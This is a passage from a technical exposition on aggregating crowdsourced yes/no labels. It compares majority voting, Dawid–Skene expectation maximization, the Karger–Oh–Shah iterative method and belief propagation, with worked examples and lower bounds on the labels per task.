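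The error bounds lead to the same comparison. Since μ = q in this crowd, the bound above shows that (2/q²) log(1/ε) labels per task are enough for majority voting to reduce the error to ε. Karger and colleagues use the binomial distribution of the number of correct votes to prove that the error is at least exp(−C(ℓμ² + 1)) for some constant C, so the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to 1/q². The oracle's error is (1/2)(1 − q)^ℓ, which falls to ε after about (1/q) log(1/(2ε)) labels when q is small.

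Here are the labels per task needed to be right 99% of the time:

| Share of hammers (q) | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 6 |
| 30% | 57 | 11 |
| 10% | about 540 | 38 |
| 1% | about 54,000 | 390 |

Karger and colleagues give an algorithm that needs on the order of 1/q labels per task without an oracle, if the labels are linked and each rater does enough tasks. They also prove that no method can improve on that order for every crowd with a given q.

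For other crowds, majority voting needs on the order of 1/μ² labels per task, so q/μ² is roughly how many times as many labels it needs. This ratio is 4/3 for the Beta(6, 2) crowd, 2 for the half-hammer crowd and 10 for a crowd with 10% hammers. It can be high in an otherwise good crowd if some raters are worse than chance. In the crowd that Ok and colleagues simulated, where a quarter of the raters had p = 0.1, the ratio is 12, because those raters lower μ but add as much to q as raters with p = 0.9.

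If all raters are equally reliable, q = μ² and the ratio is 1. The best possible method weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), which is then the same for every rater, so the method becomes a majority vote and losing the links does not reduce accuracy.

Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, calculate the exact rate at which the error shrinks as raters are added, both for majority voting and for the best method that knows the raters' reliabilities. For large panels in which everyone labels every task, the error shrinks more slowly under majority voting unless every rater has the same p. If half the raters are right 90% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, the formulas give rates of about 0.17 per rater for majority voting and 0.27 for the best method, so majority voting needs nearly 60% more raters to reach the same very low error.

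A researcher with only unlinked labels can't tell how much links would have helped. If agreement between raters implies that μ = 0.5 and nobody is worse than chance, the ratio q/μ² could be anywhere from 1 to 2. If some raters might be worse than chance, it could be as high as 4.

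## Proofs about linked labels: how agreement reveals the good raters

Linked labels can show which raters are reliable. It helps to know first what the researcher would do with that information.

### The best vote when reliabilities are known

Each label adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds of the answer it favours, and because the raters' errors are independent, these contributions add up. If both true labels are equally likely to begin with, the best estimate for task i is

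t̂_i = sign( Σ_j A_ij log(p_j/(1 − p_j)) ),

where the sum runs over the raters who labelled the task. The weight is about 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time. One 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters who all disagree, but not six. A hammer has infinite weight.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and note that it is also called naive Bayes. Bonald and Combes prove that no other rule makes fewer errors. They compare the probability of the observed labels under the two possible true labels. The ratio of these probabilities has one factor per rater, and its logarithm is the weighted sum above. The result then follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about choosing between two hypotheses.

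Berend and Kontorovich also prove that the weighted vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − 1/2) log(p/(1 − p)) over the raters. Each term is at least (2p − 1)², and close to it when p is near 1/2. So if ℓ raters label a task and their squared advantages average q, the error is at most e^(−ℓq/2). The corresponding bound for majority voting has μ² in place of q.

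The weighted sum also gives a probability for each answer. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* that these probabilities are calibrated, so answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The share of votes usually isn't calibrated. When five raters who are each right 75% of the time split four to one, the vote share is 80%, but the weighted sum gives odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

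### Expectation maximization

In practice we know neither the true labels nor the reliabilities. If we knew the true labels, we could estimate the reliabilities by counting each rater's mistakes, and if we knew the reliabilities, we could estimate the labels by taking the weighted vote. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, start from a guess and alternate between these two steps. They called this procedure, expectation maximization (EM), a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the observed labels most probable.

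For the one-coin model, let w_i be the current probability that the true label of task i is +1. Each round has two steps:

- **E-step:** w_i = σ( Σ_j A_ij log(p_j/(1 − p_j)) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability.
- **M-step:** p_j is the average, over the tasks that rater j labelled, of the current probability that the rater's label is correct. That probability is w_i if the label was +1 and 1 − w_i if it was −1.

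The E-step in Dawid and Skene's method is the optimal weighted vote with estimated reliabilities. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) notes that both use the same formula, but the optimal vote gets the error rates by counting mistakes against known answers, while Dawid and Skene's method estimates them without known answers.

A small example shows what the steps do. Five raters, R1 to R5, label six tasks:

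| Task | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +5 |
| 6 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose every true label is +1, so every −1 vote is a mistake. The calculations don't use this assumption, and reversing a task's true label and all its votes would only reverse the answer. R1 and R2 make no mistakes, R3 and R4 make two each, and R5 is a spammer who happens to be right on three of the six tasks. Majority voting gets the first five tasks right and task 6 wrong.

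EM can start with the vote shares, so w is 0.8 for tasks 1 to 4, 1 for task 5 and 0.4 for task 6. The M-step then estimates reliabilities of 77% for R1 and R2, 70% for R3 and R4, and 60% for R5. The corresponding weights are 1.19, 0.85 and 0.41, so the weighted sum for task 6 is 2 × 1.19 − 2 × 0.85 − 0.41, or about 0.28. The probability that the answer to task 6 is +1 is therefore 57%, and a second round raises it to 90%.

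With more rounds, the estimates approach 100% for R1 and R2, 67% for R3 and R4, and 50% for R5. These match the raters' actual scores, but six tasks are far too few to show that anyone is infallible. A rater with a reliability of 80% would get all six right about a quarter of the time. EM treats its estimates as exact, which is probably one reason Singer and colleagues found Dawid and Skene's method overconfident on average across 39 datasets with human raters. Even so, the method's probabilities can be more useful than vote shares. On 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.8 percentage points for the method and 16.9 for vote shares.

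### Why the starting point matters

No round of EM lowers the probability of the observed labels under the model. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, EM guarantees only a local optimum, so the result depends on the starting point.

EM fails completely from some starting points. If every p starts at 1/2, all the weights are zero, every w is 1/2, and the M-step returns 1/2 for everyone. If one rater starts at p = 1 and the others don't, that rater's weight is infinite, so the inferred labels match the rater's answers with certainty. The M-step then returns p = 1 for that rater again. In the example, starting the spammer at p = 1 would make EM accept all of the spammer's labels permanently.

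Starting from the vote shares is usually more sensible, but it relies on majority voting being informative. *Spectral Methods meet EM* instead gets its starting point from how often raters agree. Write θ = 2p − 1 for a rater's advantage. If we code agreement between two raters as +1 and disagreement as −1, the average over many tasks approaches the product of their advantages. Call this average C. For three raters i, j and k,

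C_ik × C_jk / C_ij = (θ_i θ_k)(θ_j θ_k)/(θ_i θ_j) = θ_k².

Suppose the first rater agrees with the second on 86% of tasks and with the third on 77%, while the second and third agree on 74%. The three values of C are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The first rater's squared advantage is 0.72 × 0.54/0.48 = 0.81, which gives an advantage of 0.9 and a reliability of 95%.

Bonald and Combes base their method on this formula. They show that perfectly measured agreement rates determine every rater's reliability if at least three raters have a nonzero advantage and the advantages have a positive sum. With only two informative raters, the agreement rate determines the product of their advantages but not each advantage separately. For example, an agreement rate of 68% fits two raters who are both right 80% of the time, and also fits one who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time. The positive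 sum determines the signs of the advantages, as μ > 0 does for a whole crowd.

*Spectral Methods meet EM* proves that one round of EM, from a good enough start, recovers every true label with high probability, given enough raters and tasks. In the one-coin version of the theorem, every rater labels every task, and the number of raters must grow roughly in proportion to 1/D, where D is the average of (2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p)) over raters. D is twice the average rater's contribution to Berend and Kontorovich's Φ, so the theorem depends on the same quantity as the error of a vote with known reliabilities.

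The proof excludes raters who are always right (perfect hammers) or always wrong, because giving a rater infinite weight could let a small estimation error ruin the result. The paper suggests getting around this by randomly replacing a small share of the labels. The main benefit of the new starting point seems to be the guarantee, since it made little difference to accuracy in the paper's simulations. When each rater labelled about a fifth of the tasks, the error was 7.64%, compared with 7.65% when EM started from majority voting.

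### The Karger–Oh–Shah method

Karger and colleagues object that EM is highly sensitive to its starting point and that nobody had worked out how task assignment affects it. Their method covers both assigning the tasks and calculating the answers.

**Assigning the tasks.** The researcher chooses ℓ, the number of labels per task, and r, the number of tasks per rater. With m tasks, this requires mℓ/r raters. For example, 1,000 tasks with five labels each and 25 tasks per rater require 200 raters. The researcher groups the tasks into batches at random, as if printing five tickets for each task, shuffling all 5,000 and dealing 25 into each batch. Each arriving rater completes one batch.

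Sometimes a batch contains the same task twice. The expected number of such duplicates is about (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)/2, which is 48 here and does not grow with the number of tasks.

Shuffling raters across tasks keeps the sources of evidence separate. A path can run from one task to the raters who labelled it, then to the other tasks those raters labelled, and so on. In a large random design, these paths branch like a tree and rarely meet again within a few steps, so different branches give independent evidence. If the same five people always worked together, the paths would keep returning to them.

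**Calculating the answers.** The method keeps two numbers for every label. The task message x(i→j) summarises what raters other than j suggest about task i. It is positive if they favour +1. The rater message y(j→i) measures how reliable rater j appears on tasks other than i. In each round, the method updates all the task messages and then all the rater messages:

x(i→j) = Σ A_ij′ y(j′→i), summed over the raters j′ of task i except j;

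y(j→i) = Σ A_i′j x(i′→j), summed over the tasks i′ of rater j except i.

The first formula is a weighted vote of the other raters. The second adds to a rater's score when the rater agrees with such a vote on another task and subtracts from it when the rater disagrees. The amount added or subtracted is larger when the vote is more lopsided.

The rater messages start as random numbers with mean 1 and variance 1. Starting them all at exactly 1 also works but makes the proof longer. The final answer for task i is a vote of all its raters:

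t̂_i = sign( Σ_j A_ij y(j→i) ).

If the method stops after one round, it uses the starting values as weights, so the result is essentially a majority vote. From the second round on, the weights reflect how well each rater agreed with the other raters.

### Two rounds by hand

We can try this on the table above, setting all the rater messages to 1. The table shows the arithmetic, although its design is not random, since every rater labels every task. The first-round answers are the signs of the sums in the last column, so the answer for task 6 is −1.

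We compute the weights for task 6 from the other five tasks. The labels from raters other than R1 sum to +2 on each of tasks 1 to 4 and to +4 on task 5. R1 answered +1 each time, so R1's score is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12. R2 has the same score.

R3 loses 4 points on task 1 for answering −1 when the other four raters all answered +1. R3 then gains 2, 2, 2 and 4 on tasks 2 to 5, which brings the total to 6. R4 also scores 6. R5, the spammer, gains 2, 2 and 4 on tasks 1, 2 and 5 but loses 4 on each of tasks 3 and 4, for a total of 0.

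In the second round, the vote on task 6 is therefore

12 + 12 − 6 − 6 − 0 = +12,

which is the right answer. The totals for the other five tasks are 8, 8, 20, 20 and 12, so those answers remain correct.

The same table shows why each message leaves out its own label. If the task messages included every rater's vote, each rater would gain one point per task for agreeing with themselves. If the rater messages also counted all six tasks, the weights would be 16, 16, 12, 12 and 6. The spammer's 6 points would all come from self-agreement, and the vote on task 6 would shrink from +12 to +2.

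Leaving out the task itself prevents the size of a wrong majority from counting as evidence of its reliability. If the vote on task 6 helped to decide the weights for task 6, R1 and R2 would each lose 2 points for being outvoted on it.

Leaving out so much distorts the weights in a table this small. On task 1, R3 has a weight of 10 and R1 only 8, because the calculation ignores the task on which R3 disagreed with everyone. If each rater had labelled 50 tasks, leaving out one would hardly matter.

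### Why agreement reveals the right answers

The reason these updates work is easiest to see from the average label. If rater j has advantage θ_j, the expected label on task i is t_i θ_j. Suppose the true labels of three tasks are +1, −1 and +1, and three raters have advantages of 1, 0.5 and 0. The expected labels are:

| | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| t = −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
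| t = +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every row is the same list of advantages, multiplied by the true label of its task. This matrix has rank one because each entry is the product of a number from a single column (the true labels) and a number from a single row (the advantages). The actual table of labels is this matrix plus random noise, with zeros where a rater didn't label a task. The zeros shrink the expected matrix by a factor of r/m, the share of tasks each rater labels, but it still has rank one.

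To recover the true labels, we can therefore look for the rank-one matrix closest to the actual table. Its column is the table's leading left singular vector, up to scale, and the signs of the entries in this vector are the estimated labels. The usual way to compute it is power iteration, which repeats two updates:

u_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j and v_j = Σ_i A_ij u_i.

These are the message updates without the exclusions. If the noise is small enough, the u values approach the pattern of true labels and the v values approach the pattern of advantages. Power iteration finds the same leading vector from almost any starting point, except that the sign may be reversed. Karger and colleagues use this connection to explain why their method, unlike EM, isn't sensitive to its starting point. Starting with positive weights gives the correct sign when μ > 0.

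Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related method that compares tasks instead of raters. If every rater labels every task, we can multiply each rater's labels on two tasks and add up the products. The expected total is the product of the two true labels times Σ(2p − 1)². Tasks with the same true label therefore tend to receive matching labels from the same rater, whether that rater is usually right or usually wrong.

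The weights in the Karger–Oh–Shah method tend towards the raters' advantages rather than their log-odds, so a 90% rater gets four times the weight of a 60% rater, when the best ratio would be about 5.4. The difference is largest for hammers, whose votes should be impossible to overrule. The method gives up some accuracy so that it doesn't need to know the distribution of reliabilities. It is belief propagation, a general technique for combining evidence across a network, applied as if every rater were either always right or always wrong.

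### The theorem

Write c = (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q². Karger and colleagues assume that the researcher assigns tasks at random as above, that μ > 0 and that c > 1. They prove that after k rounds, the average probability of a wrong answer is at most

exp(−ℓq/(2σ_k²)) + (3ℓr/m) × ((ℓ − 1)(r − 1))^(2k−2).

As the number of rounds grows, σ_k² approaches

σ² = (3 + 1/(q(r − 1))) × c/(c − 1).

With ℓ, r and k fixed, the second term in the bound vanishes as the number of tasks grows. The error then falls exponentially in ℓq, so the number of labels per task needs to grow only in proportion to 1/q.

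The mean advantage μ affects only a start-up term, 2q/(μ²c^(k−1)), which shrinks with every round. It does not appear in σ², so two crowds with the same q have the same limiting guarantee, even if one has a much lower average accuracy. In a spammer-hammer crowd with q = 0.3 and ℓ = r = 15, two rounds are enough to bring σ_k² below twice its limit.

The saving over majority voting also depends on r. In one version of the result, the number of labels that guarantees an error of at most ε is

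(24 + 8/((r − 1)q)) × (1/q) × log(2/ε).

If r is at least about 1/q, the bracket is roughly constant and the total grows like 1/q. If raters do only two or three tasks each, the bracket grows like 1/q and the total grows like 1/q², as it does for majority voting in a spammer-hammer crowd. Raters in a worse crowd must therefore each do more tasks before the method can identify the reliable ones.

The constants in the theorem are too large to use for planning. Even with a very large r, σ² cannot fall below 3, so the first term of the bound is at best e^(−ℓq/6). For a spammer-hammer crowd with q = 0.3, this guarantees an error below 1% with about 92 labels per task, but majority voting needs only 57. At q = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an improvement, with about 276 labels per task compared with 540 for majority voting.

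The second term is the probability that paths from a task meet again, so that the graph around it is no longer a tree. The proof counts this as an error. With ℓ = r = 15 and two rounds, it takes about 2.6 billion tasks to bring this term below 1%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the required number is very large, and their simulations with 1,000 tasks suggest that the method doesn't need that many. The theorem establishes how the number of labels needed grows as the raters become less reliable.

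The theorem also applies only to the random design, in which every task gets ℓ labels and every rater labels r tasks. *Spectral Methods meet EM* describes this as a restriction. The theorem does not cover data from raters who choose how much to do, where a few may label thousands of tasks while most label a handful.

### The threshold

The condition c > 1 determines whether further rounds add more signal or more noise. To see why, suppose again that all the true labels are +1, and that the task messages currently have mean M and variance V. Consider a rater with advantage θ. The rater message adds up r − 1 task messages, each multiplied by the rater's own label, so its mean is (r − 1)θM. The next task message multiplies this by another of the rater's labels, which brings in θ a second time. Averaging θ² over the crowd gives q, and each task message combines ℓ − 1 raters, so

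new mean = (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q × M.

The noise already in the messages also accumulates. Adding up independent noise from (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) messages multiplies the variance by (ℓ − 1)(r − 1), whatever the quality of the raters. To compare signal with noise, we divide the squared mean by the variance. Each round multiplies this ratio, for the inherited noise, by

((ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q)² / ((ℓ − 1)(r − 1)) = (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = c.

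If c is above 1, the inherited noise fades relative to the signal. The raters' random mistakes add new noise in each round, which keeps the signal-to-noise ratio finite. As r grows, the final vote's ratio approaches ℓq/(1 − q), the value for a weighted vote with known advantages. So with enough tasks per rater, the method does about as well by this measure as if we had known everyone's advantage.

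If c is below 1, the noise grows exponentially relative to the signal. Each round adds evidence from more distant tasks, but the unreliable raters in between make that evidence too weak to be worth adding. In simulations by Karger and colleagues, the error rose with each extra round, and they recommend stopping after the first, which amounts to majority voting. They saw similar behaviour in other algorithms, including EM, but did not prove that every method must fail below the threshold.

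The same kind of threshold appears in a simpler problem, guessing the label at the root of a tree by counting the labels on its leaves. Each node has k children, and each child copies its parent's label with some errors, so that the correlation between parent and child is θ. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) explains that counting beats random guessing if kθ² > 1 and fails if kθ² < 1, a threshold known as the Kesten–Stigum bound. In crowdsourcing, a task's children are the (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) other tasks that its raters labelled, and q corresponds to θ. The analogy isn't exact, because tasks reached through the same rater all depend on that rater's reliability.

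The threshold gives a minimum number of tasks per rater for any q and ℓ:

| Collective quality | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 5 | ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| q = 0.3 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| q = 0.1 | 102 | 52 | 27 | 13 |

When each rater does only one task, c is zero no matter how many labels each task gets. This agrees with the result for unlinked labels.

Take three labels per task and q = 0.3. The condition becomes 2 × (r − 1) × 0.09 > 1, so each rater must label at least seven tasks. Seven is enough to cross the threshold but not enough to make iterating worthwhile. At r = 7, c is only 1.08, and the variance of the final vote after many rounds is about 16 times its squared mean. For majority voting in a spammer-hammer crowd with the same q, the figure is 3.4. The iterated vote does better by this measure only from about ten tasks per rater. (This ratio is not an error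 rate, and with only three labels it is a rough guide.)

With so few labels per task, even unlimited tasks per rater can't reduce the error much. Majority voting in this crowd is wrong on about 28% of tasks. An oracle that knew every rater's reliability would still be wrong on 17%, because all three raters on a task are often spammers. The theorem gives no useful guarantee here, since its error bound stays above 50%.

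A researcher needs q to choose ℓ but usually doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues suggest starting with q = 1/2 and running the job twice with separate raters. If the two sets of answers agree on nearly all tasks, the researcher stops. Otherwise, the researcher halves the assumed q, increases the number of labels and tries again. Because the number of labels roughly doubles at each step, the failed attempts together use about as many labels as the final one, so the total still grows like 1/q.

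When the linked labels already exist, a researcher can estimate q from pairs of raters who share two tasks and check whether c is comfortably above 1. If it isn't, the researcher can use majority voting.

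## Proofs of what no method can beat

Karger and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of 1/q labels per task. A proof that nobody can improve on this has to cover every possible method, including those not yet invented. One way is to find a crowd in which even an oracle makes mistakes.

### An oracle that sometimes has to guess

The spammer-hammer crowd will do. As noted earlier, an oracle has to guess there only when all ℓ raters on a task are spammers, so its error is

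(1/2)(1 − q)^ℓ.

A real method has less information than the oracle, so it can't have a lower error. Deciding in advance to give some tasks more labels than others doesn't help either. With q = 0.3, the oracle is wrong on 8.4% of tasks when each has five labels. If half the tasks have three labels and half have seven, the average is still five, but the error rises to 10.6% because it increases more on the tasks with three labels than it decreases on the tasks with seven.

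Statisticians call this a minimax lower bound. It limits how well any method can do on the worst crowd with a given q, so proving it requires only one such crowd on which every method does badly. A method could still do better on another crowd with the same q.

Setting the oracle's error equal to a target ε gives

ℓ = log(1/(2ε)) / log(1/(1 − q)),

which is about (1/q) log(1/(2ε)) when q is small. Karger and colleagues state a simpler and weaker version for q up to 2/3, in which no method can reach an error of ε with fewer than (1/(2q)) log(1/(2ε)) labels per task. They also prove that (32/q) log(2/ε) labels are enough for their own algorithm, if each rater does at least 1 + 1/q tasks and the job is large enough. Both numbers are proportional to 1/q, so no method can improve on the algorithm by more than a constant factor for every crowd.

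That constant factor can be very large, however. Here are the labels per task for an error of 5% in a spammer-hammer crowd with q = 0.3:

| | Labels per task |
|---|---|
| Simplified lower bound for any method | 4 |
| Oracle | 7 |
| Majority vote | 29 |
| Proved guarantee for the algorithm | 394 |

The guarantee requires more than 13 times as many labels as a plain majority vote needs. Much of the excess comes from rounding up to get a simple formula, but the underlying theorem also requires more labels than majority voting in this crowd, as in the earlier comparison for a 1% error. A researcher can therefore use the theory to adjust the number of labels when the crowd changes, but not to choose that number in the first place. If a pilot job shows that 12 labels per task are enough with one crowd, a similar crowd with half the collective quality will probably need about 24.

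### Choosing tasks as the labels come in

So far, the researcher has assigned all the tasks before seeing any labels. Buying a seventh label for a task on which the first six raters agree seems wasteful when another task is split three to three. In an adaptive scheme, the researcher would use the labels already collected to give the next rater the tasks still in doubt.

We can't tell from the crowd of perfect hammers whether this helps in general, because an adaptive oracle does too well on it. The oracle could buy labels for each task until one came from a hammer, which takes 1/q labels on average. With q = 0.3, it would get every task right using an average of about 3.3 labels per task.

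Karger and colleagues therefore use imperfect hammers, for example raters who are right 90% of the time. Each contributes 0.8² = 0.64 to collective quality, so hammers must make up q/0.64 of the crowd for its collective quality to be q. Suppose an oracle reveals each rater's reliability as soon as the labels arrive. If k hammers have labelled a task, the best possible answer is still wrong with probability at least (1/2) × 0.1^k, even when they all agree. Each task needs several labels from hammers to make the error small.

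The researcher can choose which tasks the next rater sees, but not whether the next rater is a hammer. Every label therefore has the same chance, q/0.64, of coming from a hammer, and each hammer's label costs 0.64/q labels on average. This leads to a lower bound for adaptive schemes of

(0.27/q) log(1/(2ε)) labels per task,

which is again proportional to 1/q. Karger and colleagues conclude that "asking questions adaptively does not help!"

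That claim is too strong for anyone with a limited budget. With q = 0.3 and an error of 5%, the lower bound for adaptive schemes is about two labels per task, while the guarantee for the fixed design requires 394. An adaptive scheme could therefore need far fewer labels than the fixed design, even if both scale the same way. But a fixed design lets all the raters work at the same time.

The result also depends on the assumptions that all tasks are equally difficult and that raters never return. Khetan and Oh (2016) prove in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* that adaptive schemes can improve the scaling when tasks differ in difficulty. If the researcher could rehire raters, it would be worth using some labels to find a hammer and then giving that hammer all the remaining tasks, at one label each. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and say that adaptive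 designs can reach their full potential only with a reliable reputation system for workers. They mention several methods for finding and reusing good workers, but note that researchers had tested these only by replaying old datasets as if they could rehire anyone in them. A company with its own long-term contractors is in a much better position to try these methods.

### Two raters who agree on everything

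When some raters are perfect hammers, an adaptive scheme can beat every fixed design without an oracle. Karger and colleagues give an example that divides m tasks into √m blocks of √m tasks each. New raters label the entire first block, one after another, until two of them agree on every task. The researcher accepts those answers and moves on to the next block.

Two hammers always agree, while two spammers agree on all 100 tasks in a block with probability 1/2^100, which we can ignore. Each block therefore needs two hammers, and finding them takes 2/q raters on average. As long as the budget is more than 2/q labels per task, the error shrinks towards zero as the job grows.

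With 10,000 tasks, q = 0.3 and a budget of 10 labels per task, no fixed design can have an error below 1.4% in this crowd, because sometimes all ten raters on a task are spammers. The adaptive scheme has an error of at most about two in a billion.

It works because two people who agree on 100 tasks must both be hammers, who are never wrong. Without perfect raters, the method fails. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of tasks, so the chance that they agree on all 100 is about two in a billion. The researcher would spend the whole budget on the first block and guess the rest. Raters who are right 99% of the time would agree on a whole block of 100 about 14% of the time, but a job with a million tasks has blocks of 1,000, which lowers the chance to about two in a billion again. Karger and colleagues point out that without perfect workers the error approaches one half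 as the number of tasks grows, whatever the budget per task.

Smaller blocks would let more pairs through, but they wouldn't restore the result. When two raters who are each 90% accurate agree on a task, they are both wrong about 1.2% of the time. More labels can reduce this error, but the lower bound for imperfect hammers then applies.

### Questions with known answers

A researcher can also mix in tasks with known answers, called gold questions. If a rater gets 9 of 10 right, the rater's other labels should probably get a high weight.

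Gold questions inside the job can't change the scaling. At best, they reveal each rater's exact reliability, and the lower bound holds even for an oracle given that information. Karger and colleagues say that such questions can still improve the constant factor, and the table above suggests that this could help a lot.

The number of gold questions matters because the researcher pays for labels that give no new answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a rater provides, or 10 for a rater who gives 100 labels. The rule comes from jobs such as estimating a product's price, and it assumes that the researcher judges raters by the gold questions alone. For yes/no tasks, 10 questions give only a rough estimate of a rater's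 accuracy, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points if the rater is right 75% of the time. With linked labels, it makes sense to use the rater's agreement with other raters as well. Reusing a small pool of gold questions is risky because workers start to notice and flag the repeats.

An entrance test can do more because it raises q itself. In the earlier example, a five-question test raises q from 0.3 to about 0.93. For a target error of 5%, the test reduces the number of labels an oracle would need per task from seven to one. The lower bound still holds after the test, but with the higher q. Karger and colleagues add that researchers typically don't have to pay for qualifying questions.

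### Buying quality

Karger and colleagues' rule for choosing between crowds amounts to minimising c/q, where c is the price of a label. Mixing crowds can't bring c/q below that of the best single crowd. In the earlier example, the first crowd had q = 0.5 at 6 cents a label, so its c/q is 12 cents, and the second had q = 0.25 at 2 cents, so its c/q is 8 cents. An equal mixture has an average price of 4 cents and a q of 0.375, which gives a c/q of 10.7 cents. The first crowd would match the second if it cut its price to 4 cents.

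This rule assumes a method that can use q, which requires linked labels. With unlinked labels and majority voting, the researcher should instead compare μ² per unit of cost, which can reverse the choice. Suppose a crowd of half hammers and half spammers charges 3 cents, and a crowd in which everyone is right 75% of the time charges 2 cents. The first has twice the collective quality for 1.5 times the price, so it is the better buy if the labels are linked. But both crowds have μ = 0.5, so a researcher who can only count votes should hire the cheaper one.

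Paying the same crowd more does not reliably raise q. Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Mason and Watts in which higher pay made people respond faster but not better. Mason and Watts's explanation was that workers who are paid more also think their work is worth more, so they are no more motivated than before.

### Belief propagation

An oracle that knows every rater's reliability is a demanding standard, since a real researcher has only the labels. A fairer standard is the lowest average error that any method could achieve with the same data. If we know the distribution of reliabilities in the crowd, we can in principle reach that minimum by calculating the probability that each task's true label is +1, given all the labels in the job, and choosing the more probable label.

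The difficulty is the amount of arithmetic. How much a label should count depends on how reliable its rater is. Estimating that reliability depends on the right answers to the rater's other tasks, which must themselves be inferred using other raters' labels. The exact calculation for one task therefore adds up a term for every possible combination of true labels on all the other tasks, which means 2^199 terms when there are 200 tasks.

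Belief propagation replaces this sum with two smaller calculations, which it repeats:

- For each task and each of its raters, it uses the other raters' labels to find how probable each true label is.
- For each rater and each of the rater's tasks, it uses those probabilities on the rater's other tasks to find how likely the rater is to be right on this one.

The Karger–Oh–Shah method has the same structure, but belief propagation can use a realistic distribution of reliabilities in the second step. Suppose the distribution is Beta(α, β), and we know that a rater was right on k of n other tasks. The odds that the rater is right on the next task are then

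(α + k) to (β + n − k).

With the Beta(2, 1) distribution that Liu, Peng and Ihler recommend, a rater with no other tasks has odds of 2 to 1 of being right. A rater who was right on all five other tasks has odds of 7 to 1, or a probability of 88%. In the earlier example with six tasks, EM's final accuracy estimate for two such raters was 100%.

We usually don't know whether a rater was right on the other tasks, so the method averages over the possibilities. Suppose a rater has labelled one other task, and the other raters' labels suggest that this label is right with probability w. Under a Beta(2, 1) prior, the odds that the rater's next label is right are 1 + 2w to 1. They are 3 to 1 if the other label was certainly right, 2 to 1 if it was equally likely to be right or wrong, and 1 to 1 if it was certainly wrong.

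A rater with r tasks has 2^r possible patterns of right and wrong answers, but the probability of a pattern depends only on how many answers are right. Liu, Peng and Ihler use this to cut the computation per rater to about r(log r)² steps. They also show that majority voting is the special case of belief propagation that assumes all raters have the same reliability, above one half.

### When belief propagation is optimal

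If the links between tasks and raters form a tree, belief propagation gives exactly the right probabilities. Real jobs contain loops, so this isn't guaranteed. Ok and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no other method can label a larger share of tasks correctly than belief propagation, even with loops.

The theorem assumes the one-coin model, with reliabilities drawn from a known distribution. It also assumes that tasks are assigned at random, with ℓ labels per task and r tasks per rater. The mean advantage must be positive, and q must be below 1. If q = 1, every rater is either always right or always wrong, and simpler methods work. The number of labels per task, ℓ, must be above some constant that depends on the crowd and on r, and the number of tasks must grow without limit.

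The proof starts from one task and adds the raters who labelled it, the other tasks they labelled, and so on for k rounds. In a large random design, this neighbourhood is almost always a tree. An oracle that is given the true labels of the tasks at the tree's outer edge does at least as well as any real method. Belief propagation makes the best use of the raters' labels inside the tree, but it isn't given the true labels at the edge.

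Those distant labels would help little if each task has enough raters, because the nearby labels already provide most of the information about the task's true label. Ok and colleagues show that, under this condition, the influence of the edge at least halves with each round, so after k rounds the error of belief propagation is within 2^(1−k) of the best possible error.

This is a strong result about the limit, but it has little bearing on a job of ordinary size. The theorem allows at most log log n rounds for n tasks. With a million tasks, that means two rounds, and the theorem then bounds the gap only at 50 percentage points, which is no guarantee at all. Bringing the bound below one percentage point would take eight rounds, which would require the number of tasks to have more than a thousand digits. Ok and colleagues also don't say how large ℓ has to be, and they mention that typical jobs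 use three or five labels per task.

Ok and colleagues' simulations are more encouraging. With 200 tasks, belief propagation came very close to the oracle for every crowd and design they tried, including designs with few labels per task. They gave this version the true distribution of reliabilities, which a researcher usually doesn't know, so they also tested a version that estimates the distribution from the labels. It did almost as well after two rounds of estimation.

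They also prove a more modest result that doesn't need a large ℓ. For very large jobs, belief propagation does at least as well as both majority voting and the Karger–Oh–Shah method. Which of those two does better changes at the threshold (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1, so a researcher who doesn't know q can't be sure which to use. Using belief propagation avoids that choice. If each rater labels only one task, it reduces to majority voting.

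### The exact rate

The minimax bounds leave a large gap between the constants. Gao and colleagues close it for panels in which everyone labels every task. They prove that with m raters, the lowest possible error shrinks like e^(−mI), where

I = −(1/m) Σ_j log(2√(p_j(1 − p_j))).

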